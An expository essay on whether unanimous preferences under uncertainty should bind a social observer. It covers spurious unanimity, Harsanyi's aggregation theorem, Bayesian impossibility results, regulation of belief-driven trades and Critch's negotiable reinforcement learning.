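# Does unanimity among evaluators show shared values or shared beliefs?

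## Four ways a group can come to agree

Social choice theory is the field of economics and philosophy that studies how a group can combine its members' judgements into one. One of its basic rules, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. Few people object to this when everyone knows what each option will bring. Under uncertainty, however, a preference depends both on how good or bad a person thinks the possible outcomes are (their values) and on how likely they think those outcomes are (their beliefs), so people can reach the same preference from very different combinations of the two. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for some fifty years about how much such agreement should count in a collective decision. AI developers also face this question when they train models on comparisons made by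 human or machine raters.

### A duel that both men want

A well-known example comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two men plan to fight a duel, and either of them can still withdraw. One will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5. If a man puts his own chance of winning at p, the duel is worth this much to him:

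p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

The result is above zero only if p is greater than 5/6, or about 83 percent. Each man is 85 percent sure that he will win, so he expects 6 × 0.85 − 5 = 0.10 from fighting. This is slightly better than the 0 he gets by staying at home, so both prefer to fight.

They cannot both be right, since their chances of winning must add up to 1 and their estimates add up to 1.7. If both thought the chances were even, each would expect a payoff of −2 and neither would fight. No other shared estimate would lead both to fight either, because the first man fights only if he puts his chance above 5/6, and his opponent fights only if he puts the first man's chance below 1/6.

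The two men want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues call this spurious unanimity, a term the economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin introduced in a 1997 conference paper that a journal later published as Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. They conclude that society should not use the men's agreement to justify the duel, but they do not argue against the duel itself.

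### States, acts and expected utility

A state of the world is one way the things a person is uncertain about might turn out. The calculation above has two states, one in which the first man is the better shot that morning and one in which his opponent is. An outcome is what happens in the end, and an act assigns an outcome to every state. "Fight" leads to the first man's victory in one state and his death in the other, while "withdraw" leads to no duel in both. Probabilities represent a person's beliefs about the states. A utility function represents the person's values, which economists often call "tastes", by giving each outcome a number.

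Subjective expected utility is the rule that puts these together. For an act f and states s₁ to sₖ, a person with probabilities P and utilities u computes

V(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₖ) × u(f(sₖ))

and prefers f to another act g exactly when V(f) is greater than V(g). The word "subjective" matters, because the probabilities are the person's own. Economists distinguish here between risk, where the probabilities are already available, as at a roulette table, and uncertainty, where they are not, as at a horse race. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, explain why the distinction is important for groups. Under risk everyone uses the same probabilities, whereas under uncertainty they typically vary from one person to the next. A duel belongs with the horse race.

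Starting only from a person's preferences between acts, the statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that anyone whose preferences obey seven axioms ranks acts as if by the formula above. The preferences of each such person determine exactly one set of probabilities, but the utilities only up to a choice of zero point and unit, just as one can record the same temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

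### What the Pareto principle requires

Writers on the Pareto principle usually speak of a social observer, the person or body that forms the collective ranking. The weak version of the principle requires the observer to strictly prefer one option to another if every individual does. The strong version requires the observer to be indifferent between two options if every individual is, which economists call Pareto indifference. It also requires the observer to prefer the first option to the second if at least one person strictly prefers the first and nobody ranks the second higher.

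The Pareto principle applies to preferences, not votes. Mongin gives the example of a candidate whom everyone votes for, although some voters preferred someone else and voted strategically. Democratic principles may make that result legitimate, but the Pareto principle does not apply to it, because the voters did not share a preference.

Each version can apply at two moments. The ex ante Pareto principle applies to acts, before anyone knows the true state, and takes people's preferences as given, whatever beliefs they rest on. The ex post Pareto principle applies only to final outcomes, once no uncertainty remains. Welfare economists did without this distinction for a long time. Mongin and Pivato point out that the field's two fundamental theorems about markets assume that consumers and producers are certain of what they trade and agree on what it is.

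Both men in the duel strictly prefer to fight, so even the weak ex ante principle requires the observer to rank the duel above no duel. The ex post principle does not require this. In each state, the man who is the better shot prefers the duel's outcome to no duel and his opponent does not, so they are not unanimous.

The ex post principle alone does not determine how an observer should choose between uncertain acts. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, therefore distinguish it from what they call the ex post criterion of social welfare. Under the criterion, society forms its own preferences over acts, according to a decision theory such as subjective expected utility, and defers to individuals state by state. An observer who applies the criterion using subjective expected utility must hold beliefs about the states, and these may differ from everyone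 else's.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The most famous result about the Pareto principle under uncertainty is the social aggregation theorem, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, meaning options that yield each outcome with a known probability. Suppose that every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, that the social observer does so too, and that the observer obeys the strong Pareto principle. Then the observer's utility for any lottery must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

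W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant. With Pareto indifference alone the same formula follows, but the weights may then have any sign. Harsanyi's original text used the indifference clause and suggested the stronger one in a footnote, according to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*.

It may seem surprising that so little should force an observer to add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk make the reason visible with two people and some fruit. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and both like coconuts least. Someone tosses a fair coin. In the joint lottery, heads brings both of them the fruit they want and tails brings both a coconut. In the split lottery, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob a coconut, while tails brings Bob his strawberry and Ann a coconut. Either way, Ann has a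 50 percent chance of an apple and Bob has a 50 percent chance of a strawberry, so neither of them minds which lottery it is. By Pareto indifference the observer must not mind either. If the observer gives the value 0 to a coconut for each, the expected utilities of the joint and the split lottery can be equal only if

½ W(apple, strawberry) = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Doubling both sides shows that the value of satisfying both people equals the value of satisfying Ann alone plus the value of satisfying Bob alone. Applying the Pareto principle again, to lotteries that affect only one of them, shows that each of these two values is proportional to that person's own utility. The constant of proportionality is the person's weight.

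The argument works only because everyone agrees on the coin's probabilities. Suppose Bob believes heads has a probability of 30 percent. Ann gets her apple on heads in both lotteries and is still indifferent, but Bob now prefers the split lottery, where he wins his strawberry on tails. They no longer share the indifference that the equation depends on. Gilboa and colleagues describe this as a restriction in Harsanyi's setting, where all individuals face the same lotteries and so can differ in their values but not in their beliefs. Savage's theory allows each person to have their own probabilities, which leads to the impossibility theorems. These show that an observer who maximises expected utility cannot in general also obey the ex ante principle.

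Harsanyi believed that the weighted sum amounts to utilitarianism, but that is a separate controversy. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles and need not measure how well off they are. Mongin and Pivato accept the logical point but observe that the utilities could still measure welfare under further assumptions.

### The four patterns

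Mongin notes that in subjective expected utility theory, a person can defend a ranking of acts on only two grounds, the probabilities of events and the utilities of consequences. Two people who prefer the same act can agree or differ on each ground, which makes four combinations. Mongin allows that two people who don't share their reasons under this theory might share them under another theory of rational choice.

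Two mayors must say whether they want a railway line between their towns. In state F the line will carry mainly freight, and otherwise mainly passengers. Without the line both mayors get 0. A mayor whose town depends on its warehouses gets +4 from the line in state F and −1 otherwise. If this mayor gives F a probability of p, the expected payoff is 5p − 1, so the mayor wants the line whenever p is above 0.2. A mayor whose town depends on visitors gets −1 in state F and +4 otherwise, expects 4 − 5p, and wants the line whenever p is below 0.8. The table shows how the mayors can come to agree. The duel is the case in which people differ in both values and beliefs.

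| Pattern | One person's belief and payoffs | The other's belief and payoffs | What each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same beliefs, same values | F at 0.5; +4 in F, −1 otherwise | F at 0.5; +4 in F, −1 otherwise | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Same beliefs, opposed values | F at 0.5; +4 in F, −1 otherwise | F at 0.5; −1 in F, +4 otherwise | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Same values, different beliefs | F at 0.9; +4 in F, −1 otherwise | F at 0.3; +4 in F, −1 otherwise | 3.5 and 0.5 |
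| Different beliefs, opposed values (the duel) | Own victory at 0.85; +1 if he wins, −5 if he loses | Own victory at 0.85; +1 if he wins, −5 if he loses | 0.10 and 0.10 |

When the two mayors have the same beliefs and the same values, either could have answered for the other, so there is nothing to aggregate. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a group was unanimous.

Two mayors with the same beliefs and opposed values can agree to take a gamble. One hopes for freight and the other for passengers, but both think the chances are even and find the gamble worth taking. They know in advance that one of them will regret it, though not which one. Gilboa and colleagues find the Pareto principle convincing when beliefs are identical, whatever people's values. But Mongin holds that unanimity binds only if people share their reasons, so for him a conflict of values is enough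 to make the agreement spurious.

Shared values with different beliefs are common in politics, where, as Gilboa and colleagues remark, everyone wants peace and prosperity but people differ over how to get there. In the railway example, the more doubtful mayor gives freight a probability of only 0.3, but that is still above the threshold of 0.2. Either mayor could adopt the other's belief, or any average of the two, and still want the line. This does not depend on the particular numbers, because people with the same utilities who swap beliefs also swap expectations, and if both expectations favour the line, so does every average of them.

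The duellists could not swap beliefs in this way. If the first man came to share his opponent's view, he would put his own chance of winning at 15 percent and expect −4.1. But people can differ in both beliefs and values, as the duellists do, without their agreement depending on the difference in beliefs. Suppose the warehouse mayor puts F at 0.9 and the visitors' mayor puts it at 0.3. They expect 3.5 and 2.5, and if they later settled on 0.5, they would both still want the line, expecting 1.5 each.

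Harsanyi's sum shows the same difference. If the observer gives everyone equal weight, then for the two mayors with opposed values the line produces a total of 3 in either state, so the observer will favour it whatever the observer's beliefs. The duel produces a total of −4 whoever wins, so the observer will reject it regardless of beliefs, although both men want it. Equal weights are an extra assumption, since the theorem requires only positive weights.

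Agreement in any of the four patterns can also rest on false beliefs, including shared ones. Suppose that both mayors depend on warehouses and put the probability of freight at 0.5, when a proper survey of the traffic would have put it at 0.1. On the better estimate, the line is worth −0.5 to each of them. They agree completely in both values and beliefs, yet they favour a project that will probably leave both worse off. Mongin and Pivato construct a card game in which two players share their values and both put the probability of a Joker at 4 percent, although their combined information proves that the card is the Joker.

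An observer who learns only that both people prefer the line, or the duel, cannot tell which of these cases produced the agreement, because a single comparison is not enough to recover both a belief and a value. Savage's theorem does recover both, but it requires a person's ranking of a very large range of acts, which a public body seldom has. The dispute is therefore about which of these agreements should bind the social observer and how the observer can tell them apart.

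## Why a consistent society cannot honour every unanimous preference

When people differ in both beliefs and values, the impossibility theorems usually prevent an observer who maximises expected utility from respecting every unanimous preference. Such an observer therefore cannot usually avoid the dispute by respecting unanimity whatever lies behind it. The most obvious procedure is to average everyone's probabilities, average everyone's utilities and choose the option with the highest resulting expected utility, but even this can go against a unanimous preference.

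In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl adapts an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Alice and Bob must choose between options x and y, and there are two possible states.

| | Probability of state 1 | Utility of x (state 1, state 2) | Utility of y (state 1, state 2) | Expected from x | Expected from y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.2 | 10, 3 | 1, 6 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Bob | 0.7 | 2, 9 | 9, 2 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
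| Average | 0.45 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 | 6.0 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, but an observer who uses the averages chooses x. Changing the observer's beliefs would not help, because on the average utilities x is worth 6 in both states and y is never worth more than 5. Changing the weights could help, since an observer who counted Bob's utilities three times as heavily as Alice's and adopted Bob's probabilities would expect 5.8 from y and 5.05 from x. The example therefore leaves open whether a single choice of weights and beliefs could respect every unanimous preference.

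### A proof for finitely many states

No such choice exists unless the observer ignores someone. The proof is short in a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963 and that Mongin applies to groups in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*. There are finitely many states, and an act can yield a lottery with known chances in any of them, so a coin toss can decide between two whole acts.

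Everyone agrees on the coin's chances, even if they disagree about the states, and that is enough for Harsanyi's theorem. We can treat each act as if it were a single outcome, whose utility for a person is the expected utility that the person calculates from it using their own beliefs. For two people, the Pareto principle then gives

V₀(f) = a₁V₁(f) + a₂V₂(f) + b

where V₀ is the observer's own expected utility. This is the step that needs Harsanyi's theorem. The rest is arithmetic.

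Suppose two acts differ only in state s, where one yields outcome x and the other yields y. The terms for all the other states cancel, which leaves

p₀(s)[u₀(x) − u₀(y)] = a₁p₁(s)[u₁(x) − u₁(y)] + a₂p₂(s)[u₂(x) − u₂(y)]

So in state s, person i's utility has weight aᵢpᵢ(s), the person's general weight multiplied by the probability they assign to that state.

The observer's utility function u₀ is the same in every state, so the rate at which a gain to one person makes up for a loss to the other is also the same in every state. The ratio of a₁p₁(s) to a₂p₂(s) must therefore be constant across states. If neither general weight is zero, the ratio of p₁(s) to p₂(s) must be constant too. Each person's probabilities add up to 1, so that constant must be 1, which means the two people have the same beliefs. If their beliefs differ, at least one of them must have a general weight of zero.

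Suppose the warehouse mayor assigns a probability of 0.8 to the new railway carrying mainly freight, and the visitors' mayor assigns 0.2. With equal general weights, the warehouse mayor's utility counts for four times as much as the other's if the line carries mainly freight, and for a quarter as much if it carries mainly passengers. A single utility function cannot weight the two mayors' utilities both 4:1 and 1:4. Even probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 produce a contradiction, because the ratio is about 0.98 in one state and 1.02 in the other.

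A side bet between the mayors makes the conflict easier to see. If the line carries freight, the visitors' town pays the warehouse town an amount worth one unit of utility to each of them. If it carries passengers, the payment goes the other way. Each mayor expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units from the bet, so both want it. But the gains and losses add up to zero in either case, so an observer who weights the mayors equally must be indifferent to the bet, whatever the observer believes about the traffic. The Pareto principle, however, requires the observer to favour the bet because both mayors do.

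Unequal weights don't solve the problem. If the observer counts the warehouse mayor's utility twice, the mayors can double what the visitors' mayor stands to win or lose. The visitors' mayor then expects 1.2, the warehouse mayor still expects 0.6, and the weighted total is again zero in both states. A bet like this exists for any pair of positive weights.

The ratio argument assumes that the two people's utilities are independent. Economists often use a version of this assumption in which each person cares about some difference between outcomes that leaves everyone else indifferent. If the two people had the same utility function, only the sum of their weights in each state would matter, and the observer could combine their beliefs without contradiction.

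### From dictatorship to impossibility

The strong version of the Pareto principle requires every person's weight to be positive, so if two people with independent utilities have different beliefs, no observer can meet all the conditions. The weak version permits zero weights, so an observer can satisfy it by copying one person's beliefs and values. Economists call this dictatorship, although the "dictator" need not have any power or know that the observer is copying them.

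Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, studied procedures that form a group's beliefs only from its members' beliefs, and its values only from its members' values. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and the procedure as a whole to guarantee Pareto optimal decisions. They proved that the only procedures for combining beliefs that meet these requirements are dictatorial.

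The proof above did not require beliefs and values to be combined separately, so the conflict does not depend on that requirement. In 1989, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish considered two people who maximise expected utility but differ in both probabilities and utilities. They showed that, under suitable conditions, no other expected utility maximiser respects every strict preference the two share.

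Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the analysis to Savage's theory for any number of people. He studied a single group with fixed beliefs and values, rather than a procedure that must work for every group. He found that only dictatorial rules remain under the weaker Pareto conditions and some technical restrictions, and that no rules remain under the strong condition.

Mongin distinguishes a probability dictator, whose probabilities the observer adopts, from a utility dictator, whose utilities the observer adopts up to a choice of scale. One can occur without the other. Suppose two people out of three share a belief, and all three have independent utilities. An observer can adopt the shared belief, add up the utilities of the two people who hold it and give the third person no weight. This satisfies the weak principle without making anyone a utility dictator.

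The reverse happens when two people have exactly opposed values, so that any gain for one is an equal loss for the other. Suppose the first gives a state a probability of 0.8, the second gives it 0.2, and the observer weights the first person 10 to 1 over the second. The observer then has the first person's values but gives the state a probability of (0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2)/0.9, or about 0.87, which neither person believes. This observer still respects every preference the two people share. The strong impossibility theorem does not apply here because it assumes that there is at least one pair of outcomes that everyone ranks the same way, with one strictly above the other.

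Copying one person is hard to defend as a way of reaching a consensus. Metschl points out that when a decision maker consults a panel of experts, following only one of them without an independent reason to ignore the rest is arbitrary and leaves the disagreement unresolved. There is also a practical consequence for economics. Baccelli and Pivato (2020) explain in *Philippe Mongin (1950-2020)* that economists routinely use the ex ante Pareto principle to judge institutions such as financial markets, where people trade partly because their beliefs differ.

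One reply is that rational people should not have different beliefs. Harsanyi thought that any difference in their probabilities must come from a difference in information, so they would agree if they shared everything they knew. Even if he was right, a public body often has to decide before people agree, and Metschl notes that the information that would settle the matter may not exist yet.

### How the proofs use spurious agreement

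Mongin later observed that the technical assumptions in these theorems guarantee, roughly, that the Pareto principle applies to at least one genuine agreement, where people share their reasons, and at least one spurious agreement, where they don't. The proofs derive the contradiction by applying the principle to both. Without the spurious cases, the proofs fail, and Mongin reports that a non-dictatorial rule becomes possible.

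The example of two people with exactly opposed values shows why genuine agreement matters too. They never rank two outcomes the same way, so whenever they both prefer one act, their agreement is spurious. The observer can honour all of these agreements by taking one side's values and adjusting the beliefs. But if both people also preferred one outcome to another, the observer would have to count their gains in the same direction and could no longer use this method.

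Mongin regards spurious unanimity as an argument against the Pareto principle that is separate from the impossibility theorem. The theorem counts against the principle only if the observer has to maximise expected utility, and that requirement must first be defended. The argument from spurious unanimity depends only on the premise that an observer should have reasons for a ranking and should draw them from the individuals' reasons.

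### Letting utility depend on the state

The proof also assumed that the observer values an outcome equally in every state. This is often unrealistic for individuals. An umbrella is worth more in the rain. In the standard example from insurance economics, money may matter much less to someone in the state where they die. Economists call a utility function that varies in this way state-dependent.

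Mongin shows that the paradox disappears if the observer's utility may vary without limit from state to state. In the railway example, the observer can weight the mayors 4:1 if the line carries freight and 1:4 if it carries passengers, and so respect every preference they share. Some economists think it is acceptable to change the weights in this way. But the observer's choices then no longer reveal any particular belief, because one can raise the probability of a state, reduce all the utilities in that state by the same factor, and leave every choice unchanged. Mongin thinks that accepting this gives up much of what made the theory Bayesian, since the theory was supposed to tie choices to definite probabilities.

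In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed an intermediate theory that separates a person's beliefs from their state-dependent utilities by using information about what the person would prefer if they held some other, given probabilities. When Mongin applied the theory to groups, he found a weaker form of the impossibility. It requires stronger technical assumptions than before and holds only for the states on which he imposed them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1991), in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, likewise found that two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities can depend on the state and can be identified. State-dependence therefore solves the problem mainly when it is so unrestricted that we can no longer say what the observer believes.

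### Giving up precise probabilities

Perhaps expected utility is too strict a standard for people who don't have precise beliefs. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that people may reasonably depart from it when they face ambiguity, meaning they don't know which probabilities to use. One popular model represents such a person's beliefs as a set of probability distributions and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility within the set.

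Unanimity can be hard to interpret because evaluators may want the same thing for different reasons. In *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) imagine a country that must decide whether to install an expensive defence for its fish stocks. If the sea warms by 3 degrees or more, predators will wipe out the fish unless the defence is in place. If it warms by less, the defence will only reduce the catch. The fishing and technology industries have the same set of beliefs, which allows for a rise of anywhere from 2 to 4 degrees. The technology industry wants the project because it would be an investment in its own product, while the fishing industry wants protection against the worst case.

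Here everyone has the same beliefs, but the agreement is still fragile. If a neighbouring country had promised to let the fishermen use its waters after a large temperature rise, they would no longer need the protection and would oppose the project. Danan and colleagues call this spurious hedging. They also report a 2008 theorem by Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud, which covers groups whose values differ. If some members are sensitive to ambiguity, no social preference can satisfy the Pareto principle without dictatorship, even when the principle is limited to cases of shared beliefs. *Harsanyi’s theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) reached a similar conclusion for a wide class of models of choice under uncertainty. The exception is when everyone, including the decision maker, maximises subjective expected utility with the same beliefs.

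This conflict is easier to avoid if people may decline to rank some acts. In Truman Bewley's model, a person prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every probability distribution the person takes seriously. Suppose the warehouse mayor considers probabilities of freight from 0.4 to 0.8, and the visitors' mayor considers those from 0.2 to 0.5. The warehouse mayor would no longer want the side bet, because it loses 0.2 on average if the probability of freight is 0.4. An observer can now respect every preference the mayors share and give weight to both mayors, using any probability from 0.4 to 0.5, where their ranges overlap.

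*Robust Social Decisions*, a 2016 article by the four economists who devised the fishery example, proves the general result. The observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, and every probability the observer considers must be in the set of every person with positive weight. If the warehouse mayor's range began at 0.6, the mayors' ranges would not overlap, and the observer would again have to ignore one of them. Incomplete preferences help because people who are less sure of their beliefs agree to fewer bets.

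Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, found that this rescue depends on treating every probability within a range as equally plausible. In his model, plausibility can fall off gradually. Each probability distribution p has a number c(p), which is zero for the most plausible distributions and rises for less plausible ones. A person weakly prefers f to g if, for every p,

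expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p

f can still be preferred to g if it does somewhat worse under a far-fetched distribution. Nakamura proved that an observer with preferences of this kind can give positive weight to everyone only if there is some distribution that all of them consider most plausible. In Bewley's model, the observer can give positive weight to two mayors whose ranges run from 0.40 to 0.60 and from 0.41 to 0.61. But if one mayor finds 0.50 most plausible and the other 0.51, the observer has to ignore one of them, even if both think nearby figures are only slightly less plausible.

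Nakamura's result is striking because he assumes little about the observer, whose preferences may be incomplete and even intransitive. He also weakens the Pareto principle, requiring only that the observer respect unanimous rankings of certain outcomes and defer to each person about acts that affect only that person.

This complicates Mongin's diagnosis. Suppose each mayor is deciding whether to insure their own town against a lack of freight, with no effect on the other town. The mayors' interests are not opposed, and no disagreements cancel out, but an observer who defers to both must use a probability of 0.8 when judging one policy and 0.2 when judging the other. The conflict with consistent beliefs therefore arises even without anything like the duel. Mongin's restriction would still exclude these cases, since the mayors do not rank the outcomes alike, but the example shows how much an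 observer gives up by adopting it.

### The choice that remains

Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017), in *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, describe the problem as a conflict between two rules of dominance. Pareto dominance favours an act that everyone prefers. Statewise dominance favours an act whose outcome society ranks higher in every state. The two rules conflict if the original side bet carries a fee of 0.1 units for each mayor. Both mayors still expect to gain 0.5, but for an observer who weights them equally, the bet produces a total loss of 0.2 whatever the railway carries.

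An observer who keeps statewise dominance and follows expected utility must override the mayors. According to Mongin, most writers on the theorem prefer to drop the Pareto principle because they regard the observer's rationality as indispensable. A more modest response is to restrict the principle, as Gilboa and colleagues do by applying it only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. The observer can then average beliefs and add up utilities. Either way, if the observer's beliefs differ from a mayor's, the observer will sometimes disagree with that mayor about insurance that affects nobody else.

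An observer who always follows the Pareto principle has to approve the side bet even with the fee. This violates statewise dominance, because society ranks the bet's outcome as worse in every state. Ceron and Vergopoulos propose a compromise in which dominance binds only when the Pareto principle favours the same act. Their observer combines a weighted sum of the individuals' expected utilities with a separate expected utility for society, so neither unanimous preference nor statewise dominance is enough to settle the choice.

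## Unanimity binds whatever its reasons

Defenders of the ex ante Pareto principle accept that it sometimes requires an observer to approve a bet that lowers the total in every state, but they think overruling everyone would be worse.

They argue partly from respect for people's own judgement. People may usually change careers or put their savings into a restaurant based on their own estimate of the chances, even if others don't share it. An observer who kept people's values but replaced their beliefs would often decide differently from them, and could hardly claim to be deferring to them.

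There is also no neutral authority on which belief is right. When two people disagree about an event, an observer may know that at least one of them is mistaken without knowing which. The observer's own estimate is another opinion and may be less accurate than either of theirs. If a choice affects only the people who make it, overriding it leaves each of them worse off by their own estimate and benefits nobody else.

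These grounds are most persuasive for private bets, which economists and lawyers have debated in connection with financial regulation. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed that an agency approve financial products only if people would probably use them more often for insurance than for gambling. Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, questioned whether society should stop such trades, why it should treat beliefs as a special case, and how anyone could enforce the rule.

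### Duffie's challenges

Duffie imagines two investors who want to bet with each other. Both know that they are trading only because their beliefs differ, and the bet harms nobody else. Posner and Weyl object that they cannot both gain. The bet only moves money between them and makes both incomes less predictable, so people who dislike risk will lose from it on average. Duffie accepts that no single set of probabilities would give both investors an expected gain, but replies that the investors already know this and still want to bet.

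Society's belief that it knows which investor is right may not be enough to justify intervention. Duffie's example is a sceptic who thinks a market is in a bubble and trades with people who don't expect a crash so soon. A rule against trading on unusual beliefs could stop the sceptic even when the sceptic was right, and regulators often have no statistics to test either side's beliefs. Duffie is more open to intervention when a gambler has an addiction with a demonstrable neurological basis.

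He then asks why a regulator should let people trade because their tastes differ but not because their beliefs do, since he regards both as personal. The same choices can come from an unusual belief or, if utility depends on the state, from a common belief and unusual utilities. Under a ban on belief-driven trades, an investor's right to trade would depend on which description was true, although no choice could reveal it. The policy would also change abruptly if the utilities departed even slightly from the ones that produce this exact match. A difference in beliefs could then no longer fully explain the choices, so the regulator would have to permit the trade as a matter of taste.

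One answer is that beliefs and tastes differ even if people's choices don't show it. Evidence can prove a belief wrong, and two people's beliefs can contradict each other, as the duellists' do, but two people can want opposite things without either being mistaken. Duffie's argument is therefore stronger against a regulator who sees only trades than against the moral distinction between beliefs and tastes.

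The same ambiguity makes enforcement difficult. An airline may buy oil contracts to protect itself against a price rise, and an investor may buy the same contracts because they expect one. Duffie uses a standard model in which two traders are equally averse to risk and disagree only about average outcomes. In this model, a trader with different beliefs behaves exactly like one who shares the other's beliefs but already has some exposure to the risk. A regulator could demand proof of the exposure, but the trader could reply that money matters more to them in some circumstances than in others, and Duffie asks how anyone could check that.

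Many useful trades also look like speculation. A market maker buys from clients who want to sell at once, and holds the asset hoping to profit. If a client is selling because they expect the price to fall, the client and the market maker may disagree about where the price is going. Other traders trade on research and make prices more accurate, which Posner and Weyl would not want to discourage. On an anonymous exchange, an algorithm may split one order among many buyers, so there may be no pair of people whose beliefs a regulator could compare.

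### A theorem in favour of laissez-faire

Crès and Tvede (2018), in *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, prove that a regulator whose decisions satisfy three axioms must permit every trade that all the participants want, even if it knows exactly what everyone believes and wants. The regulator in their model has no information of its own about which state is likely.

Their Unanimity axiom requires the regulator to permit any trade among people with identical beliefs if all of them expect to gain. Merge-Proofness of Autarky applies when several groups do not trade with one another and the members of each group share a belief. If the regulator permits each group's trade separately, it must also permit the trades when someone submits them together. Conversely, Independence of Irrelevant Trade requires a regulator that permits a combination of two unrelated trades to permit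 each alone.

In Crès and Tvede's example, Ann and Bill want to bet a dollar on whether the oil price will be above $100 in a year. Neither minds risk, and each thinks they have a 2/3 chance of winning, so the bet raises what each expects to have from $1 to about $1.33. Critics of speculation would ban it. To show that the axioms require the regulator to permit the bet, Crès and Tvede add Cai and Djal, who dislike risk and would each have very little money in one of the two states.

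| Person | Probability of a high price | Attitude to risk | Money before trading (high price, low price) | Money after trading (high price, low price) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2/3 | Neutral | $1, $1 | $2, $0 |
| Bill | 1/3 | Neutral | $1, $1 | $0, $2 |
| Cai | 2/3 | Averse | $2, $0.10 | $1, $1.10 |
| Djal | 1/3 | Averse | $0.10, $2 | $1.10, $1 |

Ann and Cai have the same belief, and they agree that Cai will pay Ann $1 if the price is high and Ann will pay Cai $1 if it is low. Ann expects a profit and Cai gets insurance, so by Unanimity the regulator must permit the trade. Bill and Djal also share a belief, and they make a similar agreement in which Bill pays if the price is high and Djal pays if it is low. The regulator must permit this too, and by Merge-Proofness it must permit both trades together.

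But the four people would end up with the same amounts if Ann had bet with Bill while Cai traded with Djal. A regulator that judges trades by their results must therefore permit that combination too. By Independence, it must then permit the bet between Ann and Bill on its own.

The general proof works the same way. For each person in a proposed trade, one can imagine partners with the same belief who would gladly take the other side. The regulator must permit each of these trades, then all of them together, and then the original trade without the partners. The partners do not have to exist, because the axioms apply to the regulator's decisions about every possible economy.

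A critic is most likely to reject Merge-Proofness. When the trades are combined, no single belief would make both Ann and Bill want their own part, so a test that requires such a belief would block the package even if Ann and Bill never dealt with each other. Crès and Tvede think blocking it would be excessive. If a thousand pairs like Ann and Cai wanted to trade, a single pair like Bill and Djal would stop them all.

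Crès and Tvede also describe a case that favours the critic. Two people can each take a pink pill or leave it. One choice saves whoever makes it and the other kills whoever makes it, but the two people disagree about which is which. If one of them asks a regulator for permission to follow their own belief, the regulator has no basis for objecting. If both ask, the regulator knows that one of them will die. Crès and Tvede admit that this is troubling, but they compare it to religion. By the reasoning of Pascal's wager, no probability of God's existence between 0 and 1 could justify both one person's observance and another's lack of it, yet the state does not usually intervene. The regulator in the pill case also does not know which person to stop.

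Independence is also open to question. In the four-person package, Cai and Djal gain insurance they badly need, and a critic might approve the package for their sake. Without them, only the bet is left. Crès and Tvede reply that removing them adds no speculation. But a critic who judges trades by their effect on everyone's total welfare has a reason to treat the two cases differently.

A regulator might try to avoid the theorem by examining each contract separately and letting Ann trade with Cai but not with Bill. Crès and Tvede object that the difference between the two packages exists only in the clearing house's accounts. Traders would also waste time looking for partners who could help them get around the rule.

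### Weights that follow predictive success

A regulator can follow the ex ante principle by leaving people alone, but someone who must act for several people needs a decision rule. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what that rule must look like. He considers a machine that serves two principals, who may be individuals, companies or states. Before the machine starts work, the principals choose its policy, which specifies what it will do after every possible series of observations. The policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs.

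If the principals can also choose between policies at random, every Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their expected utilities, each calculated from that principal's own beliefs. A principal's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, so each possible observation counts in proportion to the probability that the principal gave it. After observing o, the machine must therefore choose the action a that maximises

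w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁(U₁ given o and a) + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂(U₂ given o and a)

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the principals gave to the observation, and the other two terms are the utilities that they would now expect from the action. This resembles the earlier proof that the weights must vary from state to state, except that the machine learns about the state as it goes along.

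Suppose the weights start equal, and the machine observes something to which one principal gave a probability of 0.8 and the other gave 0.2. The weights are now 4:1. A second observation with the same probabilities would make them 16:1, while one with the probabilities reversed would return them to 1:1. Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of competing hypotheses in the same way, but here the principal who predicts better gains influence over the machine's goals. Critch remarks that the machine behaves as if a single hidden fact determined both how the world works and whose values are right. If the principals have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

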